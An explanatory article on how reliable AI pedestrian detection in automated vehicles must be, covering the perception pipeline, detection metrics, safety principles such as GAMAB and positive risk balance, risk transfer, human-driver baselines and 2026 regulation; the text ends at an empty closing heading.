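# Reliability requirements for AI that replaces existing systems: pedestrian detection in automated driving

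## How an automated vehicle detects a pedestrian, and what it replaces

Pedestrian detection means finding people on foot in a vehicle's sensor data early enough for the vehicle to brake or steer around them. In an ordinary car, the driver watches for pedestrians, often with automatic emergency braking as a backup. In an automated vehicle, an *automated driving system* detects them. This is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is on. An AI system that takes over a safety task like this is commonly required to be at least as accurate, consistent and reliable as the person or system it replaces. A detector can do well on one of these three properties and badly on another.

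### From the sensors to the brakes

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, divides the usual driving software into four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception consists of detection, tracking and prediction, and each step feeds the next.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) on a dry street when a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. She is three metres to the side of the car's path and starts to cross at 1.4 metres per second. If the car does not slow down, it reaches her after 2.9 seconds, when she is about a metre into its path. With firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop (its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). All the processing therefore has to finish, and the brakes have to come on, within about 1.9 seconds of her first step.

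**Sensing** turns light and echoes into data. A camera delivers a grid of coloured pixels many times a second, rich in detail but with no direct measure of distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses, times their reflections and delivers a cloud of points, each with a position in three dimensions. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It gives a coarse picture of shape, but the shift in the echo's frequency also reveals how fast an object is approaching or receding. (The woman is walking almost at right angles to the radar beam, so her own speed barely registers.)

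**The detector** turns the sensor data from one moment into a list of objects. It is normally a deep neural network, a program that learns its task from labelled examples. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* explains that the network gives each object a box marking its position, a category such as pedestrian, car or truck, and a confidence score, which is meant to express how likely the category is to be correct. The entry for the woman might read "pedestrian, 0.83, 40 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right". Entries with a score of 0.83 can be relied on to be right 83 per cent of the time only if the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes and adjusted them.

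Networks tend to propose several overlapping boxes for one person. A clean-up step keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards its near-duplicates of the same category. The software also drops every box whose confidence is below a fixed value, the *confidence threshold*. If the threshold is 0.9, the woman disappears from the list, even though the network responded to her.

A car with several kinds of sensor has to combine their data. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses "late fusion", in which camera, lidar and radar each have their own detector and the tracker merges the results. Other designs merge the data earlier.

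**The tracker** takes in these lists and links the boxes that belong to the same object from one moment to the next. It produces a track for each object, with an identity (such as object 17), a position, a velocity and a category. Stratil and colleagues regard matching new boxes to existing tracks as the central challenge of this step. On a crowded pavement, for example, the tracker can swap the identities of two people who pass each other.

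Velocity is harder to get than one might expect. Suppose the detector delivers ten lists a second and places the woman to within 10 centimetres. Between two lists she walks 14 centimetres. An error of 10 centimetres at each end can turn that into anything from 6 centimetres backwards to 34 centimetres forwards, so she might appear to be retreating to the kerb or running at 3.4 metres per second. Trackers therefore smooth over many moments, often with a Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It predicts the object's new position from the last position and velocity, and then corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. In one dimension the correction is

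$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}})$$

where $x_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted position, $z$ the measured one and $K$ a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the detector is precise and low when it is noisy. If no box matches the track, there is no $z$, and the tracker carries the woman forward on prediction alone. After some number of empty moments, which the engineers choose, it deletes her track.

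Some systems also map obstacles without classifying them. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lidar-centred design in which the raw lidar returns also feed an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of space are free and which hold an obstacle. This grid can show an object that the detector has failed to recognise.

**Prediction** uses the tracks and context, such as the road layout and other road users, to produce one or more likely future paths for each object. The simplest method extends the current velocity: the woman has three metres to go at 1.4 metres per second, so she enters the car's path after 2.1 seconds. Half a second earlier, while she was still standing on the kerb, the same method would have predicted that she would stay there indefinitely. Such methods are easy to inspect and need no training, but they work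 badly when people react to one another. Stratil and colleagues report that learned models dominate current research. Prediction also depends on the object's category, because the software predicts different movements for a pedestrian than for a parked car. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing the road after its software had changed its classification of her several times.

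**Planning and control** use the predicted paths, the free space and the car's intended route. The planner produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. If the pedestrian's predicted path meets the car's, the planner has to choose a trajectory that brakes or swerves. Control then turns the trajectory into commands. In a car without pedals, a component such as a linear actuator converts the electronic brake command into braking force. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to measure the stopping distance of such cars from the moment the system transmits that command. For cars with a pedal, the measurement starts when the driver presses it. Both measurements leave out the time taken to notice the pedestrian, so a car could pass the brake test easily and still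 hit the woman in the example. If the command is sent half a second too late, the car is travelling at about 35 km/h when it reaches her.

Some vehicles replace this chain of separate steps with an "end-to-end" system, a single learned model that goes from raw sensor data to a planned path, and sometimes to the controls. Companies such as Wayve and NVIDIA have adopted this approach. According to Stratil and colleagues, engineers can inspect what passes between the steps of a modular chain, but errors accumulate and useful context is lost along the way. An end-to-end model can reason about the whole scene at once, but it is harder to validate because it no longer produces explicit perception outputs. Engineers can't simply count the pedestrians it missed, for example, because it doesn't produce a list of boxes to check. "Unified" designs combine two or all three of the perception steps in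 one network and still produce outputs that a person can read.

### The driver and the emergency brake

An automated driving system mainly replaces a human driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, divides the driving task into steering, speed control, monitoring of the surroundings, response to objects and events, planning of manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Monitoring includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and preparing to respond, so a driver performs roughly the same steps as the whole chain described above. SAE International notes that competent drivers do this intermittently, sampling the road scene and looking away briefly to read a sign or adjust the heating.

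SAE International grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The car has only 1.9 seconds to respond to the woman in the example, which is too little time to rely on a takeover. When a pedestrian appears this late, a Level 3 system, like a Level 5 system, must respond without human help.

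The car may also already have *automatic emergency braking*. The US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) defines this as a system that detects an imminent collision with vehicles, objects or road users in or near the vehicle's path and automatically brakes to avoid or soften it. The standard is meant to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where the driver brakes too little or not at all. For pedestrians, the system must work at speeds above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. In track tests, the car must warn the driver and then brake without touching a pedestrian mannequin. It must also not brake hard when there is no danger of a collision. In a separate test with a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to the deceleration that manual braking would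 produce.

These requirements are due to apply to the major manufacturers from September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed a delay to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report on the same proposal, quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that some kind of emergency braking is already standard on almost all light-duty vehicles. In a recent car, an automated driving system would therefore usually replace a driver assisted by automatic emergency braking.

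SAE International does not classify automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because it acts only momentarily and leaves the driver's role unchanged. If the emergency brake fails to detect a pedestrian, an attentive driver may well have braked already, whereas no driver is watching when an automated driving system fails to detect one. A manufacturer can keep a separate emergency brake in the vehicle, but SAE International treats crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system's function.

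### Two kinds of mistake

A *missed detection*, or false negative, is a pedestrian whom the detector does not report. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a report of a pedestrian or hazard that does not exist. False alarms can be dangerous too. Land Line mentions truck drivers who complained that the shadow of an overpass had set off their emergency brakes, and complaints to NHTSA about trucks that stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing in front of them.

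Two ratios summarise these mistakes. *Recall* is the share of the pedestrians present that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are correct:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct reports, $FN$ the number of missed detections and $FP$ the number of false alarms. To decide whether a report is correct, testers compare its box with one that a person drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together, and commonly accept the match if the result is at least 0.5.

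Lowering the confidence threshold makes a detector miss fewer pedestrians but raise more false alarms. Suppose 100 pedestrians are present and the detector reports 95 boxes, 90 of them correct. Recall is 90 per cent and precision about 95 per cent. With a lower threshold, it might find 97 of the 100 with 40 false alarms, for a recall of 97 per cent and a precision of about 71 per cent. The right threshold depends on how many missed pedestrians and how much needless braking are acceptable. Reducing missed pedestrians without adding needless braking requires a better detector.

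*Accuracy* is how often a detector's outputs are correct, averaged over a set of test cases. The usual score, mean average precision, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. It is useful for ranking networks but less useful for judging a car, which runs at one threshold. Fraunhofer also objects that a single average over all the test data shows little or nothing about where a network is weak.

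### Same accuracy, different detectors

In a hypothetical example, ten photographs of one street corner, taken moments apart, each show the same ten people. Detectors A and B both find nine of the ten people in every photograph, so their accuracy is identical, at 90 out of 100. Detector A always misses the person who uses a wheelchair, while Detector B misses a different person each time.

The two detectors differ in *consistency*, which is how alike a system's outputs are when its inputs are alike, whether or not the outputs are correct. Detector A is perfectly consistent. Detector B loses one of the ten people and regains another between one photograph and the next. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a way to measure consistency on video, argues that consistent errors are preferable because engineers can trace their cause more easily. That is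 a good reason to prefer detector A in the laboratory. It is a poor reason on the road, at least until somebody has fixed the fault, because detector A misses the wheelchair user in every photograph, while a tracker can usually bridge detector B's single-image gaps. Consistency alone does not make a detector good, since, as the paper points out, a detector that finds nobody is also perfectly consistent.

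*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its function without failure over a stated exposure (hours, miles or encounters) in stated conditions. The function here is to notice a person in time to brake, not just to draw a correct box in one image. Suppose the car brakes too late if the detector misses someone in five successive images, which take half a second at ten images per second. If one pedestrian in ten uses a wheelchair, and detector A misses wheelchair users in every image but detects everyone else, it fails in one encounter in ten. Detector B also misses one person in ten per image, but its misses are random and independent. The probability that it misses a given person in five successive images is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. The two detectors have the same accuracy per image, but their failure rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

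The number of encounters matters just as much. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, its reliability over $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Over ten encounters, that gives 35 per cent for detector A and 99.99 per cent for detector B. Over 100,000 encounters, which a fleet of cars could accumulate quickly in a city, detector B's figure falls to about 37 per cent. This calculation overstates detector B's reliability because low sun, a dark coat or a parked van can obscure a pedestrian for longer than a tenth of a second. Misses therefore tend to come in runs, and a run of five is much more likely than one in 100,000.

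The "stated conditions" are largely the *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and light in which engineers have designed the system to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A reliability figure for that vehicle would not apply to a city street at night. Fraunhofer suggests similar limits for the detector itself, such as people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, three to fifty metres away and less than half hidden. These limits are harder to enforce, because an operator can keep its cars in the garage when it snows but cannot stop a person who is more than half hidden from stepping into the road.

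## Why a replacement should be no worse than what it replaces

An automated driving system should be at least as safe as the driver it replaces, and the reasons for this requirement determine how strict it should be and whom it protects. The usual argument is that people outside the car bear its risks without choosing them, that they have adapted to the ways human drivers fail, and that one faulty program can fail in every car that runs it.

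### Three reasons for the requirement

Someone who hires an automated car accepts some risk in return for a ride, but the woman who steps off the kerb in the earlier example gets no benefit and never agreed to the risk. She never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone, so her lack of consent doesn't count against automated cars in particular. It does give her a fair complaint if her risk goes up for the convenience of passengers. That supports requiring automated cars to put pedestrians at no more risk than they face today, but it doesn't show that today's level of risk is acceptable. Someone who thinks human drivers kill far too many pedestrians can accept this reasoning and still ask for a much stricter requirement.

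The point about adaptation is less familiar. People on foot know roughly how drivers go wrong. They look for the driver's face before crossing, and they stay back when a car is weaving. These habits prevent some of the collisions that drivers' mistakes would otherwise cause. Let $f$ be the number of times a driver fails to respond to a pedestrian in 100,000 crossings, and let $a$ be the share of those failures that the pedestrian makes good, for example by jumping back. The number of collisions is then $f(1-a)$, and a replacement is no worse only if

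$$f_{\text{new}}\,(1-a_{\text{new}}) \le f_{\text{old}}\,(1-a_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose human drivers fail to see a pedestrian 10 times, and the pedestrian avoids a collision in 80 per cent of those cases, leaving two collisions. If an automated car gives pedestrians no sign that it hasn't seen them, they might avoid a collision in only 40 per cent of cases. Ten failures would then cause six collisions. To cause no more than two, the automated car could fail only about 3.3 times, a third as often as the human driver.

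These figures are invented, but this kind of mismatch already seems to occur between cars. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a common explanation for low-speed crashes in which a human driver rear-ends an automated car: the automated car brakes when the driver behind doesn't expect it. People will presumably learn how automated cars behave too, so this reason should matter most in the early years. It could matter again after any software update that changes that behavior.

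Automated cars in a fleet run the same program, so a bad update can endanger people around all of them, whereas a tired driver endangers only the people around one car. Koopman and Widen worry that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. They also mention events outside the car, such as a power cut that disables traffic signals for hundreds of automated cars at once.

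However, failing together doesn't by itself mean failing more often. If each of 10,000 cars fails on one day in 10,000, and the failures are independent, the fleet has about one failure a day. If all the cars fail together, the fleet has none for 27 years on average and then 10,000 in a day, so the long-run average is the same. In most cases, a fault also wouldn't affect every car at once. For example, a fault in recognising people under umbrellas shows up only where it's raining, and competing companies run different programs. Koopman and Widen themselves point out that a shared program lets the whole fleet learn from one car's mistake.

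A good record is weaker evidence of safety when cars all fail together. The fleet whose cars do so has a 96 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a failure, so a year without failures would be almost no evidence that it is safe. This is a reason to ask for other evidence before release and to require that the system perform somewhat better than the human driver.

### GAMAB and the positive risk balance

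Railway engineers faced the same problem when they replaced old trains and signalling. French railways used the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), which means "overall at least as good". The University of York blog post *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), by Simon Burton of the car-parts maker Bosch, defines GAMAB as the principle that a new system must be at least as good as any system it replaces. The European railway standard EN 50126 lists it as one example of how to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

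GAMAB suits railways well because the new signalling does the same job as the old on the same line, and the operator has years of accident records for comparison. The requirement also applies *globalement*, or overall, so engineers can make a design weaker at one point if they make up for it elsewhere.

The German Ethics Commission, which the transport ministry set up to examine automated driving, reached a similar position in 2017. Its rule 2 allows the licensing of automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now usually say *positive risk balance*. Rule 3 accepts technically unavoidable risks as long as the balance is positive. According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry in particular has since used positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety.

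Read literally, rule 2 is slightly stricter than GAMAB, because a system that causes exactly as much harm as human drivers would meet GAMAB but not rule 2. Koopman and Widen define the positive risk balance more loosely, as being no less safe than a human driver and ideally safer. Nobody could measure the difference between "equal" and "very slightly better" on real roads, so the distinction matters mainly as a statement of purpose.

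A different principle, common in British safety regulation, is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires developers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be out of proportion to the benefit. A car that is safer than a human driver but lacks a cheap and effective improvement would pass GAMAB and fail ALARP. The UK transport department commissioned *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA and its partners. The report would let manufacturers use any of these principles to argue that a system is safe enough. It recommends judging each system and deployment separately, with no universal number for acceptable risk.

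Burton also raises an objection to using GAMAB at all. He writes that one could argue automated driving is a fundamentally new technology rather than a replacement for the human driver. There would then be no existing system to compare it with.

A robotaxi may not replace a human driver at all, because its passenger might otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, expects cheap automated travel to increase the total distance driven. He adds that public transport is safer per passenger-mile than cars, so a robotaxi that is as safe as human drivers could still make travel more dangerous for the people it attracts from buses and trains. He therefore wants regulators to count deaths per head of population as well as deaths per mile.

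But the objection does not justify a lower requirement. Burton uses it to argue that matching average drivers may not be enough, because good engineering practice could achieve significantly better results. He describes a system that is more likely than it should be to misclassify highway construction workers and hit them. Most kilometres of highway have no workers on them, so the fault would hardly affect the overall statistics, yet he expects neither courts nor the public to tolerate it. On an ordinary street, the automated car still replaces a car with a driver, so a pedestrian at the kerb can reasonably compare the two, whatever engineers call the technology.

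### Better in total, or no worse for any group

"No worse than the driver" can mean that total harm doesn't rise, or that harm doesn't rise for any group of people or in any kind of situation. GAMAB and rule 2 consider only total harm, so a system can easily satisfy them while increasing harm to one group.

Koopman and Widen give the US death rate as about one for every 74 million miles driven, so human drivers cause about 100 deaths in 7.4 billion miles. Suppose 20 of those killed are pedestrians, close to the real US share, and an automated system drives the same distance in the same conditions. The day-night split and the figures for the automated system are invented.

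| Deaths in 7.4 billion miles | Human drivers | Automated system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Pedestrians in daylight | 5 | 3 | −40% |
| Pedestrians after dark | 15 | 21 | +40% |
| All | 100 | 64 | −36% |

The system saves 36 lives and has a clearly positive risk balance. But it kills 24 pedestrians, compared with 20 killed by human drivers, and makes walking after dark 40 per cent more dangerous.

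A defender of the total can reply that most people both ride and walk. If riding halves in risk, they can come out ahead even though walking at night gets worse. That's true up to a point. Leave daytime walking aside, and let $w$ be the share of a person's present road risk that comes from walking after dark. Her new risk, as a multiple of the old one, is

$$0.5\,(1-w) + 1.4\,w = 0.5 + 0.9\,w$$

This exceeds 1 when $w$ is above about 56 per cent. A night-shift cleaner who walks to work and rarely gets into a car faces greater risk so that people who ride can be safer.

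Protecting every group is difficult because pedestrians can be divided into ever smaller groups. Pedestrians after dark, for example, can be divided by whether it is raining, then by age, then by clothing. If the groups are small enough, any system will be worse than human drivers for at least one of them. A system that is safer for a small group can also look worse by chance. Suppose human drivers would kill five people in such a group, and the system is 20 per cent safer, so that it would be expected to kill four. If deaths occur at random (a Poisson distribution), the system will still kill six or more about 21 per cent of the time. With ten such groups, the probability that it looks worse in at least one is about 91 per cent. A workable rule therefore has to name the groups beforehand and allow some tolerance.

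Accuracy, consistency and reliability should each be compared separately with the old system. Human drivers have no per-image accuracy to compare with, though, and reliability matters most to pedestrians. Consistency also helps pedestrians predict what the car will do.

### The case against waiting

Kalra and Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that people keep dying in ordinary crashes while deployment waits for automated vehicles to become more than slightly safer than human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, the report popularised the idea that a 10 per cent improvement should be enough to deploy. On this view, any measurable fall in deaths would be a reason to start sooner.

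About 40,000 people a year die on US roads. By a rough calculation, if automated cars drove a quarter of the miles and were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they would save about 1,000 lives a year. Holding them back for eight years, until they were 90 per cent safer, would mean about 8,000 more deaths, and more still if the cars could have improved by learning from their time on the road.

This argument is consistent with the floor, because a car that is 10 per cent safer has a positive risk balance. It is an argument against requiring a large margin. Koopman and Widen describe a more radical, utilitarian version, which would accept extra deaths now to get very safe cars sooner. People today would bear the extra risk for a benefit that would go to others later and might not arrive. They have not consented to that risk, which is a reason for the floor and a direct objection to this version.

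A 10 per cent threshold is hard to apply because nobody can tell early on whether a system has reached it. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each, while human drivers averaged one death per 74 million miles. The UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites later research by the robotaxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo claims 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. That is far more than a 10 per cent improvement, but it comes from one company and concerns injuries, not deaths. Human drivers would cause less than one death on average over that distance, so a 10 per cent difference in deaths, in either direction, would be too small to detect.

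Koopman and Widen's main reply is that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They expect an industry that relies on total deaths alone to lose public trust, however low the total is. In the example above, the later cars would save 9,000 lives a year and the early ones 1,000. If early crashes caused a backlash that delayed the later cars by a year, 8,000 more people would die, which would cancel the gains from eight years of early deployment.

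Koopman and Widen base their prediction of such a backlash mostly on thought experiments. They also cite a survey by Liu and colleagues, in which people found a system tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable only if it was about a hundred times as safe. Survey answers may not predict what people will tolerate once robotaxis are common.

### What a good total can hide

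*Risk transfer* occurs when total harm falls but harm to some identifiable group rises, as in the table above. Koopman and Widen list children, older people, road workers, cyclists and people with disabilities among the groups for whom this would be hardest to accept. They also cite a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which recommended that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if the total falls. Detector A in the previous section, which missed the wheelchair user in every photograph, would cause this kind of transfer.

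Koopman's later essay describes an extreme case in which all US cars become automated and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He says he doesn't expect this to happen. The example combines two objections, that more children die than before and that the cars drive recklessly.

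In a hypothetical case from Koopman and Widen, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but each remaining death occurs because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. No group need be worse off, but the outcome is still wrong because the cars break a rule that any driver could keep, and people die as a result. This is *negligent driving*, conduct that falls short of the care an ordinarily prudent person would take. Tesla has in fact recalled vehicles that didn't come to a complete stop at stop signs.

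Criminal and civil courts judge people on the act in question. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want courts to treat computer drivers the same way, with the manufacturer as the responsible party. Under their "reasonable driver" test, a court compares what the car did in a particular crash with what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done in the same situation. If the car did as well, the manufacturer isn't liable for its driving. If a reasonable driver would have avoided the crash or made it less severe, the manufacturer is liable, however good the fleet's record is.

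For the woman at the kerb, the court would ask whether an attentive driver would have started to brake within the 1.9 seconds available. This question is much easier to answer than one about deaths per billion miles, and it protects people who belong to small groups, because a court doesn't have to count victims across crashes. But it applies only after somebody has been hurt, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to license a car. It could also excuse too much. If a lidar detects a man in dark clothes whom no human driver could have seen, and the software doesn't respond, the car has still done no worse than a reasonable driver. In a later essay, Koopman partly addresses this by asking whether the car did everything reasonable to avoid the crash, with less attention to whose fault it was.

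The *risk subsidy* is a problem with the baseline, the measured performance of whatever the new system replaces. New cars often have automatic emergency braking, and many older ones don't. Suppose the average car has 100 crashes over some distance, and a new car with emergency braking has 60 when a person drives it. If switching on an automation feature raises that to 67, the manufacturer can truthfully say that its cars crash a third less than the average car. But the reduction comes entirely from the newer equipment, and the automation adds back seven crashes.

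Koopman and Widen support this with an estimate by Goodall (2023) that early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off. The cars were reportedly still much safer than the US fleet as a whole, so the choice of baseline matters. For a recent car, the fair comparison is the same model driven by a person with automatic emergency braking working. The estimate isn't evidence about robotaxis, because drivers had to supervise the feature continuously, and the title of Goodall's paper describes the data as sparse.

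The type of road used in the baseline can matter as much. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A system that drives only on the safest type could match human drivers there and still look about five times better than drivers on the most dangerous type.

Koopman addresses all these problems by setting a separate limit for each and requiring a system to meet every one. Doing better than required on one can't make up for falling short on another. He accepts that this may save fewer lives at first. If a regulator blocked the system in the table, 36 people it would have saved would die in every 7.4 billion miles. The regulator might avoid part of that loss by licensing the system only for daylight, when it is safer for pedestrians too.

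### The law in December 2026

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The Department for Transport's draft of 17 June 2026 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department considers this standard higher than the average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that imposing one would delay the benefits, much as Kalra and Groves had argued. It also decided against a numerical target, because British trials are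 too small to produce statistically significant results soon and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road.

The draft relies on ten principles that mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and responding to hazards. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. Another of Koopman's thought experiments, in which every car in a city drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old, gives some reason to doubt this. The 18-year-old has passed a driving test, and an examiner might find no specific fault in the cars, but the city's roads could become more dangerous because drivers under about 25 have more crashes than older ones. The Act does provide a check by requiring the transport secretary to report every year on how the vehicles perform against both aims.

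Under Principle 6 of the draft, which deals with risk transfer, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" provides the tolerance that a rule about groups needs, but the draft doesn't quantify it, so it's unclear whether the 20 per cent rise in pedestrian deaths in the table would count. Principle 10 requires comparisons to use human drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places and circumstances. It doesn't mention the equipment in the human-driven cars, so it would prevent a risk subsidy only if "circumstances" covers automatic emergency braking.

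The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is one of two United Nations texts on automated driving systems. A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Countries may then write it into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as relying on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence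 that the vehicle is safe enough, and setting no single performance figure.

The companion text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles. According to the Department for Transport, its general standard is that an automated driving system must be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it becomes binding after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. It will not bind countries that have objected or postponed its application.

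When Koopman and Widen described the rules in early 2024, the prevailing test in the European Union and the United States was the absence of unreasonable risk. European manufacturers need a government certificate, based on independent tests, before they can sell a vehicle. Some of these certificates are issued under UN regulations, one of which, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, already uses a competent and careful driver as the standard for situations it doesn't specify.

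US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no regulator approves a vehicle before its release. NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds an unreasonable risk, usually through a recall to correct one specific defect. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, it considers factors such as the severity and likelihood of the harm, the usefulness of the product and the feasibility of removing the risk. Koopman and Widen say that NHTSA would have to expand its traditional approach dramatically to ban a vehicle merely because it crashed more often than human drivers. Koopman writes in a later essay that, under the recall system, even the most dangerous car on the road counts as safe enough until somebody identifies a particular pattern in its crashes.

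## How well human drivers and existing braking systems avoid pedestrians

Whether an automated car is safer than a human driver depends on which driver it is compared with. The baseline could be the average driver, a sober and attentive driver, or a person driving the same model of car with automatic emergency braking turned on.

Suppose average drivers hit 100 pedestrians over some distance. Drunk or distracted drivers cover 10 per cent of the distance but hit 28 of the 100. The sober and attentive ones therefore hit 72 people in 90 per cent of the distance, which is a rate of 80 over the whole of it. Suppose also that automatic emergency braking prevents a quarter of the average drivers' collisions. An automated car that hits 90 people over the same distance then gets these results:

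| Baseline | Pedestrians hit | Automated car, with 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average drivers in cars without emergency braking | 100 | 10% fewer |
| Sober, attentive drivers in the same cars | 80 | 12.5% more |
| Average drivers with emergency braking | 75 | 20% more |

With these invented figures, the car would meet the previous section's 10 per cent threshold but fail the other two comparisons. An attentive driver with emergency braking would be an even stricter baseline, though probably by less than a quarter, because emergency braking helps most when the driver isn't watching.

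### What a baseline has to match

Koopman and Widen sort the factors that change human crash rates into the driving environment, the vehicle, the driver and the victim. In one of their examples, a new automated car drives on empty city streets in fair weather. The average human driver it is compared with has a twelve-year-old car with outdated safety features, and also drives in snow, at twilight and on dangerous secondary roads.

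Whether an automated car appears safer than human drivers can depend on road type alone. The fivefold spread in Pennsylvania's death rates per mile, mentioned earlier, runs from the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll motorway, to highways outside the Interstate system, and is about as large as the safety margin that people in Liu's survey called tolerable. Koopman and Widen give one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom, so a car that only matched American drivers would be about 2.6 times as deadly as British drivers.

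A fair baseline weights the human crash rate in each set of conditions by how much the automated car drives in them:

$$B = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the human crash rate in condition $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the automated car's miles driven in that condition. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles by day and 4 at night, and drive a quarter of their miles at night. Their overall rate is 1.75. The fair baseline is 2.5 for a robotaxi that drives half its miles at night, and 1 for a car that drives only by day. Using the overall human rate of 1.75 for both would make the robotaxi look worse than it should and the daytime car look better.

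*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses public data to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years. It excludes freeways because the driverless cars didn't use them in that period. The result depends heavily on which city's human drivers are used for comparison. Human drivers had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.63 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.56, which is 35 per cent below the rate for human drivers there and 66 per cent below the rate for those in Phoenix.

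They could not match the time of day or the type of vehicle, because the human mileage figures aren't broken down by either. About 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones. That could mean Waymo's cars are worse at night, or that robotaxis do more of their driving then. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reproduces a company post about two new studies of time and location, factors that Waymo says crash analyses often overlook.

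Crash reporting also differs between automated cars and human drivers. Federal rules made companies report very slight contacts, whereas about a third of US injury crashes go unreported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each incident description and kept only incidents in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 6 of the 39 incidents in which an automated car and a pedestrian made contact. The comparison is fairer as a result, but it depends on judgement and includes very few pedestrian cases.

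They point out that the average driver measures how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate, but only the first can be made directly from crash records. The second requires data or assumptions about what an attentive driver would have done.

### What human drivers achieve

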